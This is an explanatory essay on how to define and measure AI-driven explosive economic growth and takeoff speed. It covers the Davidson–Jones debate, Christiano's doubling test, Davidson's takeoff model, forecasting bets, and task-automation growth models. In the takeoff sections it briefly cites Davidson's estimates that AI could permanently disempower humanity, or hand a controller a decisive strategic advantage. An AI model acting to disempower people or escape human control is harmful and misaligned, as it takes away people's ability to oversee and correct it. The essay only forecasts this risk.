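In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, the economist Benjamin Jones told Davidson that he considered 30% growth very unlikely, partly because it is so hard to imagine. He wrote that at that rate, income per person would double every 2.5 years and be 1,000 times higher after 25 years. Without rounding, income would double about every 2.6 years and be about 706 times higher after 25 years. This barely weakens his objection, because income would still be 1,000 times higher after just over 26 years.

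To convey how much that is, Jones points out that US income per person is now about 100 times the minimum people need to survive. A 1,000-fold rise would therefore require all the gains in human history ten times over. But this comparison exaggerates, because growth compounds. A 100-fold rise takes 6.6 doublings and a 706-fold rise takes 9.5, so in proportional terms 25 years at 30% would contain about 1.4 times as much growth as all of history so far. Davidson replied that much early progress had gone into feeding more people, not into making each person richer, and Jones accepted this. Davidson preferred to say that ten years at 30% would involve all the technological progress of the last 100 years. (With growth at 3%, it is closer to 89 years' worth.)

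Jones also rejects the historical argument for a tenfold acceleration. Growth rose from 0.3% to 3%, but if earlier growth was 0.03%, the acceleration was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. History does clearly show that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive and said he would lean on it less, but he imagined an economist in 1600 wrongly dismissing 3% growth by the same reasoning. He also suggested counting only growth rates that societies kept up for several doublings of GWP, which rules out arbitrarily low starting points. The 1600 example is a good reply to anyone who thinks 30% growth is too strange to consider, though, as Davidson says, it doesn't show that 30% is possible.

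More of the disagreement concerns what would slow growth. To double productivity every few years, companies would have to keep replacing their equipment, and Jones expected owners of the old equipment and workers with outdated skills to resist. Davidson answered that AI could do a lot without new infrastructure, for example by giving everyone expert medical advice or guiding a plumber through a repair. He thought resistance could delay explosive growth but not prevent it permanently, because a single region that allowed full automation would outgrow the others until they copied it or it dominated the world economy.

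Davidson also pointed out that some people already consume over $1 million a year, while average GWP per person is about $10,000. Raising everyone to $1 million would be a 100-fold increase without requiring new luxuries, and would take about 18 years at 30% growth. Jones thought this changed the subject. Most countries are far behind the technological frontier because of problems such as corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he hadn't seen an argument that AI would solve them.

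His main objection is about bottlenecks, or the Baumol effect. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, yet the effect on GDP is modest because corn became so cheap. According to one of Jones's calculations, if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson thought the rise would be fourfold under a standard assumption about how easily some tasks can substitute for others. A 50% gain could sustain growth at the 30% threshold for about a year and a half, while a fourfold gain could sustain it for just over five years.

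Jones and Davidson were closer by the end of the exchange than at the start. Jones said that 30% growth for a limited period, such as a decade, seemed more plausible than sustained growth at that rate, which would make people about 250 billion times richer after a century. Davidson agreed that 30% growth becomes less plausible the longer it lasts. The definition of explosive growth doesn't specify a duration, so people can disagree about whether it will happen while expecting much the same future.

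### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Economists have not settled on one definition. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, has co-written several works that define transformative AI (TAI) differently. One definition is based on TFP. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised 2025) instead defines TAI as AI that lets capital substitute for labour closely enough to drive growth on its own. Trammell and Korinek set no growth threshold, but they expect a radical acceleration under almost any standard assumptions. In their model, automation would raise long-run growth more than tenfold even if land limited production and earned 5% of all income.

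In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they gave economists a definition based on capabilities for a conference in September 2025. They asked participants to assume "a country of geniuses in a data center". The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and means millions of systems at least as good as the best human minds in virtually all cognitive fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. This definition suits researchers who want to find out how much growth such AI would cause, because including rapid growth in the definition would assume the answer.

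*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as having "transformative effects" in the most extreme of its three scenarios. In that scenario, by 2030 AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP growth reaches 15% a year, and GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. The growth rate is half what Davidson requires for explosive growth, and is also below Cotra's 20–30%. The 32% gain takes several years, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu require that much in one year.

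Other economists use the word more loosely. Brookings' *Machines of Mind*, a report on AI and productivity, applies it to a tool that lets software engineers write code up to twice as fast. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, published in the IMF's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) compares AI's potential with that of steam, electricity and computing, and expects its full economic effect to take time. Open Philanthropy published a note to explain that by "transformative" it means something much larger than people usually mean by "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution".

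AI forecasters mostly mean something on that larger scale, though not always a growth rate. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin on the site of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra said there was a meaningful chance of as much change in the next 23 years as in the last 10,000. That is closer to Karnofsky's original comparison than to her own figure of 20–30%, and it is as hard to check as his. Using the term "artificial general intelligence" instead wouldn't necessarily help. In the same interview, Cotra described a panel that predicted that within five years AI would be able to do everything the best human experts can do, but also that more jobs would be created than lost over the following ten. When she asked some of the panellists about this, they replied that, in a sense, AGI already existed.

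## Measuring the time from significant to transformative

Forecasters can measure takeoff speed as the time between a chosen start point and end point. If AI's impact becomes significant in 2030 and transformative in 2036, takeoff lasts six years. Other milestones would give different answers, so some forecasters prefer to look at how abruptly the growth of world output speeds up.

### Christiano's doubling test

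The best-known test of that kind comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In 2018 he suggested calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He expected the same pattern at other speeds, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. As Davidson explains in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the idea is that in a slow takeoff AI has a moderately transformative impact for years before it has a massive one.

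A lot depends on what "before" means. Suppose the economy grows at 3% a year for decades and then suddenly doubles in one year. The four-year doubling will finish about seven weeks before the one-year doubling, because it includes about three years of ordinary growth as well as nearly all of the sudden growth. If the four-year doubling only had to finish first, even this takeoff would count as slow, and it's hard to think of one that wouldn't.

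Kokotajlo, who checked the test against history for the research group AI Impacts, requires the slower doubling to be complete before the faster one begins. The test seems to be informative only on that reading. He looked for times when world output doubled more than four times as fast as in any earlier doubling, and he found two. Between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, around the beginning of agriculture, output doubled in 6,000 years and probably hadn't previously doubled in 24,000. Between 4000 and 3000 BCE it doubled in 1,000 years, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000. All growth since then, including the Industrial Revolution, was slow by Christiano's test. A fast takeoff would therefore be the first in about 5,000 years, though estimates of output that far back are shaky.

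Gradual progress in AI could also fail the test. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If the AI part starts tiny, it can grow for years without much effect on the total and then quite suddenly become most of the economy.

A reply under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works out how fast AI output would have to grow. In its example, AI output adds to human output and triples every year. The economy first doubles in one year when AI output grows from 1 unit, equal to human output, to 3 units, which raises the total from 2 units to 4. Four years before that year began, AI was producing almost nothing and the total was about 1 unit. Output therefore roughly doubled over those four years, and any growth in human output makes it more than a doubling, so the takeoff is slow.

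If AI output instead grows fivefold each year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from a third of human output to five thirds. Over the four years before that, the total grows by only about a third, plus whatever humans add. By Christiano's test, this takeoff is fast, even though AI output grows at the same rate throughout.

### Ratios of successive doubling times

Davidson turns Christiano's yes-or-no test into a number by dividing the length of each doubling by the length of the next. If output doubled in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2 and then in 1, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that the ratios would be about 2, so Davidson calls ratios of 2 or less a slow takeoff and ratios of 4 or more a fast one, with no name for ratios in between.

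He calculated the historical ratios from a data set by David Roodman, who modelled the long-run growth of the world economy for Open Philanthropy. The third column gives the average yearly growth that each doubling time implies.

| Year | Doubling time (years) | Average yearly growth | Previous doubling time ÷ this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3000 BCE | 1,293 | 0.05% | – |
| 2000 BCE | 1,014 | 0.07% | 1.3 |
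| 1000 BCE | 1,081 | 0.06% | 0.9 |
| 500 BCE | 480 | 0.14% | 2.3 |
| 200 BCE | 493 | 0.14% | 1.0 |
| 1100 | 1,055 | 0.07% | 0.5 |
| 1500 | 539 | 0.13% | 2.0 |
| 1820 | 223 | 0.31% | 2.4 |
| 1870 | 83 | 0.84% | 2.7 |
| 1913 | 33 | 2.1% | 2.5 |
| 1940 | 31 | 2.3% | 1.1 |
| 1962 | 26 | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| 1977 | 15 | 4.7% | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 23 | 3.1% | 0.7 |
| 2019 | 19 | 3.7% | 1.2 |

The ratios were between 2 and 3 for four consecutive doublings up to 1913, a period that includes the Industrial Revolution, and have stayed below 2 since. A ratio of 4 would mean a sharper acceleration than any in Davidson's table. The exact values depend on the estimates used, though. Christiano's 2017 post *Hyperbolic growth* has a similar list, based on figures from the economist Brad DeLong, in which a 600-year doubling ending in 1570 is followed by a 200-year doubling ending in 1765. That ratio of 3 is higher than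 any in Davidson's table.

Davidson guessed that a couple of ratios would be 3 or 4 during the transition to advanced AI, and that later ones would settle slightly below 2. He wasn't confident, and gave a more than 20% chance to a ratio above 8. He also found it plausible that every ratio would be below 2.

### Years between two milestones

Davidson also measures takeoff in years. For AI's impact, he counts from when world economic growth reaches 5% a year to when it reaches 20%. He chose 20% because he expects people to struggle to keep up with events at that speed, though the report's summary suggests 30% as the end point. A single year above 5% wouldn't prove much, because by his figures that last happened in 2006. The five-year average was last above 5% in 1974. He would also exclude growth due to recovery from a war or disaster, and he wants new technology at the frontier to be the main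 driver.

Davidson's main measure for capabilities is the number of years in which the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate rises from 20% to 100%. He thinks that by the end of that period, AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it "wanted to". He describes several alternatives. One starts when people and AI together produce twice the cognitive output that people would manage alone, and ends when they produce ten times as much. Another starts when AI has convinced over 30% of world leaders that it will be transformative, and ends when it can give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage. The length of this last period would arguably be more useful to know, but his model can't forecast it directly because it doesn't represent world leaders or military strategy.

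Davidson sees a trade-off between the two approaches. A figure like "three years" is easy to understand, but the start and end of the period are fairly arbitrary. Ratios of doubling times are less arbitrary but abstract, which makes them harder to think about.

The economy might also pass the first milestone and never reach the second, which would leave no interval to measure. Davidson's interval starts at 5% growth and ends at 20%, so the growth of roughly 7% in RAND's scenario for AI agents would start the interval but fall far short of ending it.

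The period from significant to transformative might also never begin. Economists surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave an average probability of 14% to a scenario with very rapid AI progress by 2030, and even in that scenario the median economist expected the US economy to grow by only 3.5% a year. But small differences in growth add up, and US real GDP in that scenario reaches $54.7 trillion in 2050, $11 trillion more than in the economists' unconditional forecast. If AI accounts for the difference, it would be adding far more than $5 trillion a year in the US alone, even though growth had never reached 5%.

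### One growth path, measured each way

To see how much the choice of measure matters, suppose world output has been growing at 3% a year and stands at $100 trillion when AI begins to speed up growth. The table compares a hypothetical path with AI to a path without it, on which growth stays at 3%. Output is in trillions of inflation-adjusted dollars, and the gap is calculated from unrounded figures.

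| Year | Growth | Output | No-AI path | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103.0 | 103.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 4% | 107.1 | 106.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 6% | 113.5 | 109.3 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 9% | 123.8 | 112.6 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 14% | 141.1 | 115.9 | 25.2 |
| 6 | 20% | 169.3 | 119.4 | 49.9 |
| 7 | 30% | 220.1 | 123.0 | 97.1 |
| 8 | 45% | 319.2 | 126.7 | 192.5 |
| 9 | 70% | 542.6 | 130.5 | 412.1 |
| 10 | 100% | 1,085.1 | 134.4 | 950.7 |

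By Christiano's test, this takeoff is slow. Output more than doubles over years 5 to 8, from $123.8 trillion to $319.2 trillion, and the first one-year doubling begins a year later. The result is much closer on the eight-year version of the test. On annual figures, an eight-year doubling finishes at the end of year 7, exactly when the first two-year doubling begins. If we interpolate smoothly between the annual figures, the two doublings overlap by about three months, so the path fails the test.

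The same takeoff looks short when measured in years. Growth passes 5% in year 3 and reaches 20% in year 6, so the takeoff lasts three years by Davidson's measure. The time from AI contributing $5 trillion (taking the threshold as a level effect) in year 4 to 30% growth in year 7 is also three years, or two if the endpoint is 20% growth instead. Three years would be moderate on the scale in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries and a fast one takes minutes to days, although Bostrom starts counting later.

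So two people could agree on every number in the table while one calls the takeoff slow and the other alarmingly fast. The three years seem more informative than the word "slow" about how long governments would have to react.

The ratios are less stable than I would expect from Davidson's description of them, to judge by this path.

If we count from the $100 trillion mark, successive doublings take 6.6, 1.8 and 1.1 years, after one of 23.4 years at the old growth rate. The ratios between consecutive doubling times are 3.5, 3.7 and 1.6, which are close to Davidson's own guess and fall short of a fast takeoff. But if we count from the end of year 4, the doublings take 20.2, 3.3, 1.5 and 1.0 years, and the first ratio is 6.1, well into the range he calls fast. The ratios therefore also depend on an arbitrary starting point, which is easier to overlook.

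The task-based measure can't be calculated from output alone. By Davidson's rough conversion, AI that automates 20% of cognitive tasks adds about $10 trillion a year. In this example, AI reaches that point in year 4 if businesses adopt it as soon as it is profitable. The year in which AI could do all cognitive tasks would have to come from a forecast of AI progress.

### What Davidson's model predicted in 2023

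Davidson made such a forecast with his Full Takeoff Model, a simulation of AI research and the wider economy. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is the computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

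Davidson first estimated how long people would take to close that gap without help from AI. If effective compute grew about threefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. When he modelled investment and its bottlenecks more carefully, the estimate rose to about 12 years. He then assumed that AI would take over part of the research on chips and algorithms, and part of the work in the economy that pays for them, which cut the time to about five years.

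Those figures use his best guess for every input. He and the research group Epoch AI also ran 10,000 simulations, drawing inputs at random from the ranges he found plausible. The median gap fell to 2.9 years, partly because they threw out combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. Some runs also assumed that AI research is easier to automate than other work. A second set of simulations assumed that human-level AI would take much less computation to train.

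| Percentile | Main simulations | Lower training requirements | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 20th | 1.2 years | 0.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 50th | 2.9 years | 1.7 years | 3 years |
| 80th | 7.6 years | 3.9 years | 10 years |
| 90th | 12.5 years | 6.1 years | 20 years |

Davidson's own forecast is more spread out than the simulation results. He gave extra weight to takeoffs of less than a year, because a sudden breakthrough could carry AI across most of the gap, and to long ones, because the model leaves out many ordinary delays.

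The model also produces a path for world output. In the median simulation, output doubles every 21.1 years (about 3% growth) ten years before full automation, every 8.4 years (about 9%) five years before, and every 2.4 years (about 33%) two years before. By interpolation, growth passes 5% roughly eight years before full automation and 20% roughly three years before. AI able to automate 20% of tasks also arrives about three years before full automation. In the model, the takeoff in growth (from 5% to 20% a year) therefore ends at about the time the takeoff in capabilities (from 20% to 100% of tasks) begins.

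This comparison is rough, since the medians come from different simulations. The growth figures are also too high, as Davidson says, because businesses in the model deploy AI without delay. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post accompanying the report, he guessed that capabilities would take about three years to go from 20% to 100% of tasks, but that actual use would take about ten years to go from 20% to over 95%, provided that AI does what people want. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it had added $3 trillion a year to the economy. In that case, the $5 trillion threshold would come too late to mark when AI's impact became significant.

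These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later model of the same process, reports that the original model predicts AGI in 2040 with Davidson's preferred settings. The original model's inputs describe the AI industry of 2022, when the largest training run used about 3 × 10^24 calculations and Davidson estimated annual spending on AI software research at about $20 billion. The simulations with lower training requirements give some idea of how a more optimistic view of AI progress would change the results. They bring the median date for full automation forward from 2043 to 2033 and shorten takeoff.

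### How forecasting questions and bets settle the matter

Public forecasts about growth are more recent, and they need an exact definition of what counts. On Manifold, a prediction market where people mostly bet play money, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2027?* resolves "yes" if gross world product (GWP) in any year exceeds 130% of its highest previous level, after adjusting for inflation. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same test for explosive growth. The figures can come from the World Bank, the IMF, the United Nations or another highly credible institution, though the question's creator may exclude sources that seem unreliable. Growth in 2026 is likely to be about 3%, so the choice of source should not affect the result.

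A boom could cause arguments about the answer, because the question has no rule for adding up different countries' output. The World Bank (2026) calculates its headline figure for world growth at market exchange rates, while Our World in Data's *GDP* (2026) adjusts for differences in living costs (purchasing power parity). Suppose rich countries produce 60% of world output at market rates but 40% at purchasing power parity, and AI makes them grow by 50% in a year while everyone else grows by 3%. World growth is then 31% at market rates and 22% at purchasing power parity, so the answer depends on which measure the question's creator uses.

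*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (August 2026) specifies its terms much more fully. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person would grow by at least 15% within a year. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against it. The bet uses a single data series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and compares each quarter with the highest level recorded at least a year earlier. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors wait for the Bureau's third estimate, and later revisions don't reopen the bet. Only human beings count toward the population, in case official statistics someday include AI systems. If the Bureau abandons the series, a neutral arbiter decides.

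Despite the bet's title, AI doesn't have to be the cause. The same is true of a 2023 bet described in *Explosive Growth Bet*, in which the economist Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett that GWP would not exceed 130% of its previous peak in any year before 2043. An earlier bet between Barnett and Ted Sanders had the same condition but gave Barnett a second way to win, a 30% jump in world energy consumption, which would help him if AI transformed industry in ways that GDP didn't measure.

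All of these bets have odds of four to one, so the side expecting fast growth breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20%. The odds may understate how likely that side thinks fast growth is. Caplan and Barnett set their stakes in shares because $2,000 would be trivial after explosive growth. Even so, people who expect everyone to be far richer in that case have less reason to want the winnings, so they might hold out for generous odds even if they thought fast growth fairly likely.

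Forecasts of similar events also disagree. In September 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave Caplan an 85% chance of winning in *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet that real gross world product will not exceed 130%* (2024), which leaves 15% for explosive growth by 2043. Two months earlier, Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2043?* was at 45%.

Even forecasts on Metaculus conflict with each other. The median answer to *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020), which uses the same threshold, was 2055. That implies at least an even chance of 30% growth this century. But forecasters on a related question, listed beside Matthew_Barnett's *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* (2020), expected growth of only 11.2% in the century's fastest year. Different people answered each question, so each forecaster may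 have been consistent, but it would be unwise to quote any one of these figures as what forecasters believe.

Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018), which is based on Christiano's test, stands at 57%. But in October 2025, forecasters on WilliamKiely's *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles before 2050?* (2020) gave only a 43% chance of any four-year doubling by then. A four-year doubling can't come before a one-year doubling unless it happens at all, so if both questions had the same deadline, the first probability shouldn't be higher than the second. Some forecasters may instead be estimating which doubling would come first if output ever doubled in a year. The difference matters because a world that never grows faster than 3% a year would also have no four-year doubling, but it wouldn't have a fast takeoff either.

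Other questions name AI as the cause of growth. Whoever settles Manifold's *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?* is supposed to wait for a reasonable analysis of the cause, for example from the IMF or a consensus of economists. This is closer to what people want to know, but it leaves the hardest part, deciding whether AI caused the growth, until later. Manifold's *Will AGI cause US nominal GDP to at least double between 2025 to 2035?* mentions AGI in its title, but the fine print requires only that GDP in current dollars double, which would happen with real growth of 2.5% a year and inflation of 4.6%.

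## How much GDP the automation of tasks would add

It is easier to judge whether AI has raised output with some idea of how large a rise to expect. Economists usually start with the share of work that AI could take over and convert it into a gain in GDP. Their estimates range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of added annual growth over a decade to an economy that grows by 30% a year. The lowest estimates would fall far short of the $5 trillion threshold.

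### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

Most of the lower estimates use Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978 about how savings in one part of an economy affect the whole:

productivity gain ≈ share of GDP spent on the affected tasks × cost saving on those tasks

Suppose trucking accounts for 2% of GDP and self-driving trucks cut its cost by a quarter. Moving the same freight then takes less labour and equipment, which frees resources worth 0.5% of GDP to make other things. Total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 0.5%, and so does output if the drivers find equally valuable work.

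Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the theorem to estimate what AI would do for the US economy over ten years. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists the inputs to the 2024 version of the estimate:

- AI could affect 20% of all tasks.
- Companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks.
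- Labour costs on the automated tasks would fall by 27% on average.

Acemoglu's result implies that labour makes up about 57% of a task's cost, so the total saving per task is about 15.4%. Multiplying that by 4.6% gives a rise in TFP of 0.71% over the decade, or 0.07% a year. (The published version has 0.66%.) Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy to learn. When he allowed for harder tasks, where the right decision depends on a lot of context, his 2024 estimate fell to 0.53%.

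GDP would rise somewhat more than TFP, since a more productive economy also builds up more equipment. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use a multiplier of about 1.5 for this, which would turn a 0.71% rise in TFP into a rise in GDP of roughly 1.1%. At the same saving per task, AI would have to take over about 22% of all tasks to raise GDP by 5%, which was $5 trillion's share of the world economy when Davidson wrote. That is slightly more than the 20% of tasks Acemoglu thought AI could affect at all.

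Other economists have put different numbers into much the same formula. Aghion and Bunel's own reading of the evidence gave a median of 0.68 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's figure. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek assumed that AI would make all cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work was 60% of the economy, which gives a gain of 18%. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expects a gain of 1.5% by 2035. Acemoglu's 20% now looks like his weakest input, because it comes from ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023, and AI can do far more today than it could then.

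Davidson's rule that 10% of cognitive work is worth 5% of GDP leaves out the cost of running the AI. If AI cut the cost of that work by only 27%, the formula would give a gain of about 1.35% of GDP (27% of 5%), not counting any extra investment.

### Bottlenecks between tasks

Hulten's theorem is accurate for small changes, because it treats each task's share of GDP as fixed. Because of the Baumol effect, that share usually shrinks when a task becomes much cheaper, so further savings matter less. Economists often model this with a CES production function (CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution"). For two equally important tasks, it is

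Y = [½ x₁^r + ½ x₂^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, and x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each task done, all relative to today. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily the economy switches towards whichever task gets cheaper. If the price of one task falls by 1% relative to the other, its relative use rises by about σ%. When σ is below 1, use rises by a smaller percentage than the price falls, so the task that became cheaper takes up a smaller share of spending.

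In a hypothetical economy that only builds houses, half the workers design them and half construct them, and the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks is 0.5. If AI doubles the amount of design work, output rises by a third. If AI multiplies it by ten, output rises by 82%, and if by a hundred, 98%. Even unlimited design work would only double output, because the amount of construction work would be unchanged. Applying Hulten's theorem to the hundredfold increase as though it were a small change would wrongly give ten times as much output, because design would keep a weight of one half even though its share of spending had fallen to about 1%.

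Free design also leaves the designers with nothing to do. If they all become equally good builders, construction doubles and output reaches four times its original level. The limit depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output if the designers sit idle | Output if they become builders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1× | 2× |
| 0.25 | 1.3× | 2.5× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 4× |
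| 0.61 | 2.9× | 5.8× |
| 0.8 | 16× | 32× |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Nobody knows the right value for the whole economy. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, but note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

Davidson's growth model has a similar ceiling. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, unlimited cognitive labour would only ever raise GDP about fourfold if technology and the stock of physical capital stayed fixed. In a $100 trillion economy, that is an extra $300 trillion a year, or sixty times the threshold for a significant impact. The ceiling therefore wouldn't stop AI from adding $5 trillion, but it matters much more for transformative growth, because after the fourfold gain, GDP can only keep rising if people or AI systems build more machines or invent better technology.

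The ceiling also rises as machines take over more tasks, which seems to be how automation has worked in the past. Charles Jones (not the Benjamin Jones who debated Davidson) and Tonetti estimate that 87% of total factor productivity growth in the US private business sector between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while machines improved at their actual rate. Better machines for those tasks would have added little on their own, because the tasks that people still had to do would have limited growth.

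### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues combine Hulten's theorem, bottlenecks and a model of the labour market in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Anthropic's research institute published in September 2026. They model only the United States, and only up to the start of 2030. Without AI, GDP in their model grows by 2% a year.

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay, based on how people use Anthropic's Claude models at work. They assume that AI does 10% of the work within those tasks, based on Census Bureau surveys of businesses. Both shares then rise along S-shaped curves to levels that differ between the scenarios. The 2030 levels are assumptions, and the researchers attach no probabilities to them.

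| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work in those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving where people use AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP above the no-AI path | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock above the no-AI path | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
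| GDP above the no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The productivity gain is close to what Hulten's theorem would give. Labour earns 60% of US income in the model, and a 36% saving is 0.45 in logarithms, so for the substantial scenario

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3%.

Solving the model exactly, with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, lowers this only to 2.9%. (The 3.1% in the table also includes a small boost from faster research.)

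GDP rises by much more than productivity because automated work needs machines. When AI takes over work that people used to do, demand for data centres and other equipment rises, as does the return on owning them, so investors supply more. In the substantial scenario, this extra capital accounts for more of the rise in GDP than the productivity gain does. Unemployment lowers GDP, since people who are looking for work aren't producing anything.

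The amount of new capital depends on how strongly investors respond to a rise in its rental price. The main results assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise. If it grew by only 1%, GDP in the substantial scenario would be 6.4% above the no-AI path. If investors supplied unlimited capital at today's return, GDP would be 10% above that path. In the extreme scenario, the corresponding gains would be 21% and 43%.

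Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. They ran each complete set of answers through the model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6% by 2030, very close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of the results ran from 3% to 19%. Presumably few respondents were thinking about GDP, so this mainly shows that the scenario's inputs are close to what the public expects.

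A 5% gain is almost exactly halfway between the modest and substantial scenarios. In the substantial scenario, AI's contribution grows by more than three percentage points of GDP in 2029, so it would pass 5% early that year. In the modest scenario, it is growing about 0.4 points a year by 2030, and at that pace it would reach 5% around 2038.

Those are shares of US GDP, whereas Davidson's threshold is a sum for the whole world. Trammell and Korinek put US GDP at $29 trillion in 2024. On the no-AI path it would reach about $33 trillion by 2030, in 2024 dollars, so AI would then add roughly $0.5 trillion a year in the modest scenario, $2.7 trillion in the substantial one and $10.6 trillion in the extreme one. The US gain alone would pass $5 trillion only in the extreme scenario. In the substantial scenario, AI would also have to raise the combined output of other countries by about $2.3 trillion,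 or 2–3%, to reach the threshold.

### Models that allow explosive growth

Trammell and Korinek extend the two-task example to a large number of equally important tasks. If machines can do a share b of them and capital is plentiful, output compared with an economy in which people do everything is

[1/(1 − b)]^(1/(1 − σ))

With an elasticity of 0.5, the outer exponent is 2. Automating half of all tasks multiplies output by 4, as in the house-building economy. Automating 90% multiplies it by 100, and automating 99% by 10,000. Each time the number of remaining human tasks halves, twice as many people can work on each one.

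Output can grow fast despite bottlenecks, as long as automation keeps spreading. If machines took over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year, output would grow by about 2% a year, which is roughly normal for a rich country. If they took over 10% of them every year, output would grow by 23% a year. Capital would have to grow fast enough to supply all those machines.

Once machines can do everything, people no longer limit output, and building more machines can sustain growth by itself, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's simple model. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy describes the general condition as increasing returns to capital and technology alone, meaning that doubling both would more than double output without more workers. Natural resources could still slow growth. But in Trammell and Korinek's model, even with land earning 5% of income, technological progress of 1% a year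 would produce long-run growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% while people are still needed.

Epoch AI's GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) gives similar growth rates before automation is complete. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that world growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and that growth above 30% takes automation of about 50–70%. GATE includes bottlenecks, with an elasticity of about 0.61, but they have less effect than Potlogea and Ho expected because the supply of AI workers can grow as fast as people can make chips and improve algorithms.

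Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the default results are too extreme to take literally. They include world growth of 23% in 2027 and an optimal AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho therefore added three complications: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors don't know how much work AI will ever be able to do, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and still becomes explosive around full automation.

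This makes GATE less of an outlier than it first appears. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does 30% of all work in 2030 and the US economy grows by 15%, which is between GATE's results with and without the complications. The models differ more in how soon AI does 30% of all work than in how fast the economy grows when it does.

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for RAND, examines how much it matters whether AI can replace people. He simulates an economy like that of the United States from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only makes human researchers more productive. In "Agent World", AI agents can also do any job themselves, and companies can add more agents by buying more computing hardware. He runs 1,000 simulations with different assumptions, such as how many people's work one agent could do (from one to ten).

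Average growth is 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. By 2045, the average Tool World economy is 3% larger than it would have been without AI, still short of a 5% gain after twenty years. The average Agent World economy is 3.7 times its no-AI size, but a few simulations with enormous growth raise that average. At Agent World's median growth rate of 4.6%, the economy would be about 1.7 times its no-AI size.

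Sytsma probably exaggerates the contrast between Tool World and Agent World. Tool World assumes AI has no direct effect on ordinary production, although tools that help accountants or programmers would raise output too. Agent World assumes AI and people are perfect substitutes, so no task remains that only a person can do. He calls the two worlds boundary cases and doesn't offer either as a forecast.

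### Why the forecasts differ so much

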